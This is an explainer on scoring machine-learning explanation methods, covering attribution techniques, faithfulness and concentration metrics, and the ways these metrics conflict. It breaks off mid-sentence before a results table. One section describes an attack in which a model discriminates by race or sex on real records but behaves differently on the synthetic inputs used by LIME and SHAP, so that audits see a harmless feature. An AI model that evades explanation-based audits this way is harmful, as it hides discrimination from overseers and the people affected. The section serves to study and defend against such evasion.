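# Trade-offs among faithfulness, sparsity and actionability when scoring explanation methods

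## What does an explanation scorecard measure?

An explanation method is a procedure for explaining a machine-learning model's output. It might show why a lending model refused an applicant, or which pixels led an image classifier to label a photograph "bird". Researchers have published dozens of these methods, and two methods often explain the same output differently. An explanation scorecard is a table for comparing them. It has a row for each method, each model or each pairing of the two, and a column for each quality the evaluator cares about, such as whether the explanation accurately describes the model, how few inputs it names, and whether anyone could act on it.

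The comparison matters most when someone relies on the explanation as evidence. In the US, a creditor that turns down an application must by law give the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, so a list of plausible reasons that played no part in the decision would fail the requirement.

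### How methods produce an attribution

Most scorecards rate attributions. An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered to one output. A rationale keeps only the names of the top few features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use an example small enough to work by hand, a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the problem is to decide how much of that 1 each feature should get.

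The attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the product at (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for both features, so the attribution is (1, 1). Gradients are misleading where the output has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only about 0.034, which makes the feature responsible for the whole increase look nearly irrelevant.

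Integrated gradients is a repair for that problem. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ to stand for "nothing there", and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \left(\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt\right)\cdot(x_i - x'_i)$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is 0.993 in the levelled-off example. For the product, a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of (½, ½). With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature stays constant along the path, so the attributions become (0, 1).

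DeepLIFT also needs a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation on the real input with its activation on the reference, then passes the differences back through the network layer by layer. The features' shares again add up to the change in the output. DeepLIFT needs only one forward and backward pass, while integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300 steps.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Baseline values stand in for features not yet added. In the product with a zero baseline, whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the average is (½, ½). The exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, generally too many beyond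 about 20, so for most models the software estimates the values from samples. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of what replaces a missing feature is often the most consequential one in the calculation.

LIME generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

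Occlusion is the crudest of the six. It replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and records how much the output drops. If the output is the product of two features and equals 1, setting either feature to 0 lowers the output to 0. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 1, and the attributions add up to twice the output.

### Why there is no answer key

The three attributions for the two-variable multiplication, (1, 1), (½, ½) and (0, 1), are each correct for their own comparison. Splitting the credit evenly makes sense if both features start at zero, while giving it all to $x_2$ makes sense if $x_1$ was already present. Attribution methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

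Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that an evaluator would need to know the model's internal reasoning to say which explanation was right, but the explanation was supposed to supply that reasoning. Inspecting the heatmap doesn't help much either. If a heatmap for the "bird" photograph lights up the background, it may accurately show that the model relies on backgrounds, or it may misrepresent a model that relies on the bird. A heatmap that lights up the bird is hardly more trustworthy, since a flawed model and a flawed explanation can together produce a plausible heatmap.

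Researchers can test explanation methods by building cases where they know what the model relies on. One protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe plants shortcut words in a text dataset, confirms that the trained model uses them, and then tests whether each method ranks those words near the top. The confirmation step is essential because a model may not learn every pattern in its data. For models in actual use, evaluators have no such known answer to check against, so they mostly score properties that a good explanation ought to have.

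### The criteria, and their many names

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) presents a scorecard for neural networks that plan delivery routes, with an operational question for each of five criteria: faithfulness, concentration, stability, sanity and actionability. The table adds contrast, which Afifi's analysis also uses, and two criteria common elsewhere.

| Criterion | Question | Other names in use |
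|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the highlighted inputs drive the model's output? | fidelity, correctness |
| Concentration | Does most of the attribution fall on a few features? | sparsity, compactness, parsimony; complexity is the opposite |
| Contrast | Why this output and not its closest rival? | contrastivity |
| Sanity check | Does the explanation change when random weights replace the learned ones? | randomisation |
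| Stability | Does a copy of the model trained from another random seed give the same explanation? | reproducibility, sometimes consistency |
| Robustness | Does the explanation survive a slight change to the input? | continuity, and often "stability" |
| Actionability | Can a small change to the input lead to a different decision? | counterfactual availability |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation match what people expect? | coherence |

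Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on the input in question. "Completeness" is ambiguous. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use it as another synonym for faithfulness, while others mean the share of the model's behaviour that the explanation covers. In the mathematics of attributions, it is the rule that the attributions sum to the change in the output, which integrated gradients satisfies by construction. Researchers agree on a definition of faithfulness but not on a formula for it, and standard faithfulness metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

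Concentration and complexity scores largely measure the same property in opposite directions. Afifi reports a "clarity" score, which is one minus a rescaled entropy (a measure of how evenly the attribution spreads over the features). Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, use a "Complexity" metric that is the entropy itself. A high clarity score therefore means a focused attribution, while a high Complexity score means a diffuse one.

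Stability is the most confusing term. Afifi uses it to mean that an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained from a different random seed. Many others use it to mean that an explanation changes little under small changes to the input, which is listed as robustness in the table. A method can score well on one and badly on the other. Quantus' *User guidelines*, the manual of a widely used evaluation toolkit, describes a model that learns to use only one of two highly correlated features, then switches to the other after retraining. A faithful explanation has to change too, so low stability doesn't prove that an explanation method is bad. Dembinsky and colleagues leave agreement between retrained models out of their definition of consistency for much the same reason, since different models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

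Plausibility is the criterion most easily mistaken for faithfulness. A model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, and a faithful explanation of it will look like nonsense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates faithfulness, which it calls "correctness", from plausibility, which it calls "coherence". Metrics that compare a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object measure plausibility. A method could score perfectly on such a metric while the model relied on pixels outside the box.

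### What a row rates

Scorecards look alike whether their rows are methods or models, but the same high score supports different conclusions.

Stassin and colleagues held the models fixed, running nine explanation methods on standard pretrained image classifiers with 2,000 images per dataset. They also included three dummy methods that explain nothing (random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image) and scored them all on 14 metrics. Within one classifier, a difference between two methods' scores can only come from the methods themselves and from how the metric treats them. A high faithfulness score therefore counts in a method's favour for that model and by that metric, but it doesn't show whether the method would do as well on another model.

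When a scorecard compares models under one explanation method, differences in score can come from the models themselves. If gradients score higher on model A than on model B, gradients may suit A better, or A may depend so heavily on a few inputs that disturbing them changes its answer. Training quality also affects the scores. The Quantus guidelines warn that a badly behaved model will have useless explanations whatever the method. Some columns in such a scorecard do not depend on the attribution at all. The contrast figures in Afifi require only the chosen action and the runner-up, so they describe the route planner and would be identical under any attribution method.

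When each row of a scorecard pairs an explanation method with a model, the score belongs to the combination. To credit the method or the model alone, an evaluator has to vary it while keeping the other fixed. Afifi's grid allows this because it tests three methods on each of six models. The share of decisions that changed when Afifi perturbed the top-ranked input, averaged over the models, differed by at most 0.02 between gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. A high faithfulness score in that grid is therefore very weak evidence for the method in its row, though the three methods emphasised different groups of inputs.

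### From heatmaps to toolkits

For years the usual evaluation was to print a few heatmaps that looked right. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered nothing beyond hand-picked examples, and one in five tested the explanations on users. In place of a single verdict of "interpretable", the reviewers proposed twelve properties to assess separately, the "Co-12":

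- On content: correctness (nothing but the truth about the model), completeness (the whole truth), consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (why not some other output?) and covariate complexity (whether people can understand the features and their interactions).
- On presentation: compactness (size), composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether the explanation carries probability information).
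- On the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (fit with prior knowledge) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation).

The list is still in use; *EXCODER* (2026), on classifying time series, draws on it to choose evaluation methods.

Software for computing evaluation metrics appeared at about the same time. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) wrote that no existing tool computed them both exhaustively and quickly. Their toolkit sorts metrics into six groups, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists as faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in Quantus and 11 in OpenXAI, a toolkit that focuses on faithfulness and stability. OpenXAI also has a public leaderboard and a synthetic dataset with known explanations.

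In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), Le, Nauta and colleagues matched the 86 metrics in 17 toolkits to the Co-12 properties and found uneven coverage. Quantus covered the most properties, six of the twelve, while eight toolkits covered only one. No toolkit had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability. Context and controllability are the properties closest to whether a person can use the explanation, and Le and colleagues think user studies suit them better than automatic benchmarks. An actionability score computed by software is therefore likely to be a proxy, such as whether some small edit to the input would change the decision.

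In the same survey, Le and colleagues also computed one metric, infidelity, with several toolkits. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change that an attribution predicts and the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. For integrated gradients on a single handwritten digit, the metric's original code gave 1.21, InterpretDL 2.36, Captum 5,735 and Quantus 24,780. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the programs' different default ways of perturbing the image. All four programs ranked the three methods tested in the same order, with integrated gradients best and plain gradients worst, so comparisons within one toolkit can still be useful. A raw score copied from one paper's scorecard into another's is meaningless without the toolkit and its settings.

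## Do the highlighted inputs drive the model's output?

Nearly every faithfulness metric alters part of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. The metrics differ in what they expect to happen. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight common ones and sort them by the claim that each takes an explanation to be making:

- **Dependence:** the output should change when the highlighted features are disturbed.
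- **Retained support and invariance:** the output should hold up when the highlighted features stay and everything else is disturbed.
- **Correspondence:** the attribution's numbers should match the output changes that actually follow.

In the formulas below, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output being explained, usually the probability of the class it predicted. The evaluator keeps scoring that class even if the model would label the altered input differently. $R$ is a rationale, $x_{-R}$ is the input without the features in $R$, and $x_R$ is the input with only those features.

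### Dependence metrics

The plainest dependence metric is the deletion test. Afifi takes the $k$ locations on the route map with the highest attributions, perturbs them, and checks whether the planner still picks the same next stop. The flip rate is the share of $N$ decisions that change:

$$\text{flip@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a(x'_n) \neq a(x_n)\right]$$

Here $a(x_n)$ is the chosen action and $x'_n$ is the perturbed input. A flip rate is easy to explain to a dispatcher, but it throws away a lot. A choice that won by 51% to 49% flips at a nudge, while a choice at 99% can lose a third of its probability and stay where it is. Afifi therefore reports the drop in log-probability beside it:

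$$\Delta\log p\,@k = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x')$$

Because this is a difference of logarithms, it measures ratios. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts exactly as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. (Comparing such drops across models takes some rescaling, which a later section covers.)

Comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text classifiers, uses the plain difference:

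$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{-R})$$

A higher score is better. The score depends on how many words the rationale contains, so DeYoung and colleagues also average it over rationales made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

To produce a deletion curve, the evaluator removes features in batches, from highest ranked to lowest, and plots the model's score after each batch. A good ranking makes the score drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", averages the drops in score, so a larger value is better. PGI, the "prediction gap on important features", adds random noise to the top features and measures how much the prediction changes in either direction.

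### Retained support and invariance metrics

Sufficiency reverses the operation and keeps only the rationale:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

A smaller loss is better because it means the rationale can support the prediction by itself. The insertion curve applies the same test to rankings. It starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels from the highest ranked down, and a larger area under the curve is better. PGU, the counterpart of PGI, adds noise to the features outside the top group, and the output should change little.

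### Correspondence metrics

A rationale has no numbers to check, so these metrics need an attribution $\phi$. The formula for infidelity is:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The vector $I$ contains the amount to subtract from each feature, $\phi^\top I$ is the attribution's prediction of how much the score will fall, and the average is over many random choices of $I$.

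Faithfulness correlation is a less strict test than infidelity. The evaluator draws random sets of $n$ features, replaces each set with baseline values, and computes the Pearson correlation between the drops in the model's output and the summed attributions of the replaced features. Multiplying every attribution by ten would make the infidelity score much worse but would not change the correlation.

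Sarpong and Commey describe a third check, which tests whether the attributions sum to the change in the output. Integrated gradients always passes this check, so passing is not evidence that any single feature got the right share.

### How redundancy reverses a ranking

A model with three inputs is enough to set these metrics against each other:

$$s(x) = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

All inputs are 1, so the score is 0.9, and a removed input becomes 0.

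| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks $\{x_3\}$ above $\{x_1\}$, and sufficiency ranks them the other way around, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant. Removing $x_1$ doesn't change the score, since $x_2$ replaces it, yet $x_1$ alone supports two thirds of the score. Nothing replaces $x_3$, so removing it lowers the score somewhat, but it can't support much by itself. The two metrics still disagree when two features are allowed. Comprehensiveness then ranks $\{x_1, x_2\}$ first, because removing both leaves no backup, while sufficiency ranks $x_3$ with either $x_1$ or $x_2$ first.

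On this model, infidelity can rank the same two attributions differently depending on how many features the evaluator deletes at a time. Deleting one feature at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.3, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) has an infidelity of 0, the best possible, even though it assigns zero to the two features that together produce most of the score. The Shapley values, (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), have an infidelity of 0.06. If the evaluator deletes two features at a time, the Shapley values still get 0.06 but the other attribution gets 0.12, so the Shapley values rank better.

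The insertion and deletion curves do no better. If each curve is scored by the average of its four points, the order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ has an insertion score of 0.6, the best possible, and a deletion score of 0.6, the worst possible. Some evaluators subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, but for this model the difference is zero for all six possible orders.

The conflict isn't limited to max functions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of attributions in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four on–off features and three attributions, and each metric ranks a different attribution first. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the conflict doesn't require an oddly behaved model. They argue that the choice of metric must depend on the explanation's purpose.

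### Inputs the model never saw

Setting $x_1$ to 0 causes no problem in a formula, but setting pixels to 0 in a photograph creates a black patch, which a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may never have seen. If the classifier's confidence then drops, the patch may have hidden evidence it was using, or the classifier may just behave erratically on unusual images. Hooker and colleagues made this objection in 2019, and it applies to every metric above that replaces features with artificial values.

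The choice of artificial value strongly affects deletion scores. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one standard classifier and varying only the replacement. They tried noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages and shuffles, and filters that keep part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that an evaluator could choose one that favours a particular method.

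They also show that this happens in a linear model, which has no quirks that could explain it. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the features. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value, so occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all rank the features ideally. Adding noise to feature $i$ changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value, so the plain gradient is ideal. Both groups of methods are right about the model, but they suit different ways of changing its input.

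Insertion rankings were steadier in the same experiments, but Picard and colleagues do not see this as an advantage. An insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of its score accumulates while the image is still far from anything the model normally sees. They measured this as the distance to the nearest real image in the model's internal representation. The curve therefore favours methods that take few steps to bring the image close to what the model normally sees. Deletion curves accumulate 80% of their score on fairly normal images.

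Besides the replacement values, the result depends on the size of the patches and on whether the evaluator scores the predicted class or the true one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI.

Off-distribution inputs can be appropriate, though, depending on the purpose of the explanation. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that two common ways of generating altered records gave substantial probability to negative values of census variables that can't be negative. Such values are a defect when explaining how the model treats plausible people, but they may be useful for testing how it copes with corrupted data. The paper recommends stating which of the two is the goal.

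### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator applies the explanation method to every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each, trains a new model on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on damaged images, a drop in accuracy can no longer be due to their unfamiliarity. A large drop should mean that the explanation found the pixels that carried the information. Many popular attribution methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

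Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR's scores partly reflect information that the original model ignored but the retrained model learned to use. In the three-input example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry the same information in the data, removing $x_1$ everywhere doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model learns to rely on $x_2$.

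They also identify what they call the sign issue. A feature that supports a rival class more strongly than the predicted one can get a negative attribution, so a procedure that removes the features with the highest attributions first leaves it in place. For example, a patch of fur might count against "dog" because it is stronger evidence for "wolf". Once the other evidence has been removed, the fur is the best remaining clue to "dog", and the retrained model uses it. The explanation then gets a bad score even though it was correct to give the fur a negative attribution.

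Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain. On three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients, a smoothed variant and integrated gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR. When the top-ranked pixels were kept instead, integrated gradients came first each time. Cai and colleagues treat this as a sign that the new procedure works, because in theory integrated gradients should win. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts as support only if the theory is right, and because the procedure fills the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage, as the linear case shows.

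Retraining also takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated training runs and an explanation for every training image. A deletion test needs explanations for only a sample of test images. The least computationally demanding variant in Cai and colleagues' paper retrains only the model's final layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training passes, and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model being explained, whereas full retraining produces a new network. Results from a new network are of little use to an auditor who wants to know why a bank's existing model refused an applicant.

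Another option is to adapt the model in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as a condition of faithfulness, that a model tested by masking has seen masked text during training, so that deletion produces the kind of input it was trained on. This is probably the cleanest fix, but only whoever trains the model can use it.

### Choosing better replacements

ROAD ("remove and debias") tries to make the removed pixels less visible without retraining the model, so it takes little more compute than an ordinary deletion test. As *Smaller is Better* (2025) describes it, the evaluator removes the most relevant pixels in steps and fills the gaps by noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The evaluator tracks the model's accuracy as pixels are removed, and a sharper fall gives the explanation a better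 score.

If the neighbours predict a missing pixel well, filling it in from them restores some of the information that the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues found that no existing baseline they tested both removed the information and kept images in-distribution. Infilling with a trained image generator had the same problem. Cai and colleagues add that using a generator means losing precise control over what fills the gap. They also point out that most attributions are defined relative to a particular baseline, so scoring them with a different replacement can introduce a bias.

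Picard and colleagues propose choosing the replacement based on the model's own response. They search for an image that drives every feature in the model's second-to-last layer to zero, leaving nothing to classify, while staying as close as possible to the model's normal inputs. For most of the ordinary baselines, the classifier still confidently predicted a class when given an image consisting only of the baseline. The optimised baseline improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. It requires access to the model's internals and a separate search for each model. Two models in one scorecard are therefore tested with different replacements, so a gap between their scores could come from the baselines.

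### Using only real inputs

Someone can also exploit artificial inputs to hide a model's discrimination. In a 2019 attack by Slack and colleagues, a model discriminates by race or sex on every real record but behaves differently on the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations highlight a harmless feature. A metric that also tests the model on unrealistic records may give these explanations a good score.

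*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests a metric called AXE, which avoids this by never creating new inputs. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) For each record, AXE takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ records in the dataset that are closest on those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for the original record. The score is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation identifies the features that matter, records that are similar on those features should get the same output.

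Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the attack in ten cases across three datasets about credit and crime. In each case, they compared an explanation that correctly named the protected feature with one that named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten cases, while PGI got three wrong and PGU got seven wrong. In one credit case, PGI scored the correct explanation 0.032 and the decoy 0.148, while AXE scored the correct explanation 1.000 and the decoy 0.680.

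This is good evidence that AXE resists that attack, but the attack was an easy case. Each model relied on a single feature, so one feature was enough to recover nearly every decision. As presented, the method handles tabular data and yes-or-no outputs, and the user has to pick both $n$ and $k$. The larger limitation is that AXE measures how well the highlighted inputs predict the model's output, not whether they influence it. Suppose a lending model uses income and ignores postcode, but the two are correlated in the data. An explanation that names postcode could score well even though changing an applicant's postcode wouldn't affect the output; a deletion test would catch this error.

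Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, had already defined faithfulness over real data in a different way. Their "consistency" is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\right]$$

Their "sufficiency", which differs from DeYoung's, requires the same prediction for every input the explanation fits, even if that input received a different explanation. If "contains a zebra" explains one prediction of savannah, then every picture with a zebra should get that label. The scheme works well for rules but poorly for attributions. It is unclear when a list of numbers computed for one input "fits" another, and if nearly every input has its own list, there are few if any matching pairs to compare. SHAP gets perfect consistency automatically, because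 its numbers add up to the output apart from a fixed constant. The scores also depend on the population of inputs. If an explanation of an animal classifier overlooks marsupials, it could be fine in North America but misleading in Australia.

### When the score becomes the target

If insertion and deletion curves define faithfulness, a network can be trained to produce heatmaps that score well on them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM, which attaches a second network to a frozen image classifier and trains it to output heatmaps. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with blur, zeros or noise. The second network is rewarded according to how much probability the classifier still gives to its original class. Ranking pixels isn't a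 smooth operation, so the method adds random noise to the ranking and trains with an approximate gradient.

Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet images for each classifier and tested on 1,000 others. Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve, computed with blur, minus the area under the deletion curve, computed with zeros.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
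|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |
| Mean of the four | 0.494 | |

Averaged over all four classifiers, RISE, which repeatedly masks random parts of the image, scored 0.422, and NEMt, an earlier method that also trains a second network, scored 0.423. Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16, even though it was trained for the score. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts each heatmap in one pass, while most competing methods query the classifier about the particular image.

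A high score on unseen pictures shows that the pixels Ra-NEM ranks highest preserve the classifier's prediction when the rest are blurred, and that blacking them out weakens it. But the score is not independent evidence that Ra-NEM explains better than its rivals, since most of them, unlike Ra-NEM, never trained on blur and zeros. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who argue more generally that optimising a deletion score finds the sequence of edits that changes the prediction most, which need not describe how the model handles an intact image.

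Møller and colleagues reply that they used several replacements and random values of $k$ to avoid fitting one version of the test. In one side experiment on ConvNeXt, a version of Ra-NEM trained with noise alone scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three replacements, although the score uses no noise. So Ra-NEM probably isn't just learning the quirks of blur. But noise, blur and zeros all produce images that no camera takes, and the experiment can't show that the ranking holds for the unaltered photograph. Running Ra-NEM on a classifier with a planted shortcut would be a more independent test, because the right answer would be known without relying on the curves.

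## How concentrated is an explanation, and what does concentration cost?

A faithful attribution can still be unreadable if it spreads credit thinly over thousands of pixels. Concentration scores are meant to detect this. Their main weakness is that most of them never run the model, though this also means they take almost no computation.

### Scores that read only the attribution

The three common scores all begin by turning the attribution into shares. A feature's share is the size of its attribution, ignoring the sign, divided by the total:

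$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

Afifi reports two scores based on these shares. The first, focus@k, adds up the $k$ largest. The second, clarity, is one minus the entropy of the shares, after dividing the entropy by the highest value it can take with $d$ features:

$$\text{clarity} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Clarity is 0 when all features have equal shares and 1 when a single feature has everything. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, needs the shares sorted from smallest to largest:

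$$\text{Gini} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (2i - d - 1)\,p_{(i)}$$

It also starts at 0 for equal shares, but its maximum is $(d-1)/d$, or 0.75 for four features.

These scores can disagree about which of two attributions is more concentrated, for example A = (0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15) and B = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

| Score | A | B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| focus@1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| focus@2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |
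| Clarity | 0.11 | 0.14 | B |
| Gini | 0.275 | 0.30 | B |

A has the largest single share, but B leaves only 0.2 for its last two features, where A leaves 0.3. An evaluator who reports focus@k for a single $k$ therefore determines which attribution wins by choosing $k$. Computing focus@k for every $k$ shows whether the choice of score matters. If one attribution's focus@k is at least as high as the other's at every $k$, clarity and Gini can't rank it lower. They can contradict focus@k only when the two curves cross, as they do here.

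None of these scores depends on which feature got which share. Reordering A as (0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.5) leaves every number in its column unchanged, although it moves half the credit from the first feature to the last. The attribution (1, 0, 0, 0) gets the best possible value for every score, even if the model doesn't use the first feature.

### A score that consults the model

Effective complexity doesn't have this blind spot. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that pin down the output to within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

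$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x_{M_k}, Z)\big)\right] < \varepsilon\right\}$$

$M_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features, which keep their real values. $Z$ stands for the random values given to all the other features, and $\ell$ measures how far the new output is from the original.

Suppose a model sums four features with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and all four equal 1. Each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so on average the output falls short by half the free features' combined weight. Attribution A describes this model exactly. Fixing its top feature leaves an average error of 0.25, so with a tolerance of 0.3 the effective complexity is 1. Swapping A's first two numbers ranks the feature with weight 0.2 first. Fixing that feature leaves an average error of 0.4, so the effective complexity rises to 2. The swap does not change focus@k,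 clarity or Gini.

Effective complexity requires many more runs of the model and a decision about how to draw the random values, which brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. It also uses only the ranking, so it can't distinguish a top share of 0.9 from one of 0.3. If a model's output barely varies, every attribution scores 1.

The name "effective complexity" can also refer to different scores. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez separately count the non-zero attributions, which doesn't involve the model, and the "effective complexity" in the Quantus toolkit is a similar count of attributions above a threshold. Two scorecards can therefore use the same column heading for a score that uses the model and one that doesn't.

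### Do the measures agree on real heatmaps?

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared five concentration measures on ImageNet heatmaps from six attribution methods and six classifiers. The measures were the Gini coefficient, normalised entropy (one minus clarity), the entropy of the heatmap's grey levels, and two measures of how well the heatmap compresses as a JPEG.

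Which method was most concentrated depended on the measure. By normalised entropy, it was ERIG, the paper's own method, on all six classifiers. By the Gini coefficient, it was IDGI, an earlier variant of integrated gradients that weights features by their squared gradients, on five of the six. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI gives a few isolated pixels extremely high scores, which raises the Gini coefficient, but leaves a noisy background. ERIG has no such extreme pixels and a much less noisy background, which lowers the entropy.

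That probably explains part of the disagreement, but the measures were computed from different numbers. Myana and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient from one visualisation of each attribution and the other four measures from an 8-bit greyscale rendering. For plain integrated gradients on the ViT-Base classifier, they report a normalised entropy of 0.998, which is almost perfectly even, and a Gini coefficient of 0.70, which is very uneven. A single set of shares with entropy that high couldn't have a Gini coefficient above about 0.25. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from how they prepared the maps, and we can't tell from the comparison how much comes from the formulas.

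Their more important point doesn't depend on the preparation. A map focused on the object and a map focused on a few scattered noise pixels can have the same concentration score. Scramble a heatmap's pixels into salt-and-pepper noise, and its Gini coefficient and both entropies stay exactly as they were. (The JPEG measures do change, because compression depends on neighbouring pixels, but they can mistake sharp object boundaries for noise.)

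Myana and colleagues' real example of concentrated noise, IDGI, is less convincing. Its maps overlapped least with the outlines of the objects, with a score of 0.007 on ViT-Base against 0.120 for ERIG. But any very sparse map should overlap little, because ten pixels cover almost none of a bird's outline even if all of them are on the bird. Overlap with an object also tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. On the faithfulness tests for the same classifier, the two methods nearly tied, with insertion scores of 0.692 for IDGI and 0.693 for ERIG, and deletion scores of 0.494 and 0.490.

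### Concentration changes the faithfulness scores

Scorecards usually give concentration and faithfulness separate columns, as though they were independent measurements. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found that they aren't. Their integrated gradients and SmoothGrad heatmaps (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) were much sparser than those of methods such as RISE. To find out whether sparsity affected the scores, they blurred the finished heatmaps and ran the tests again. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier:

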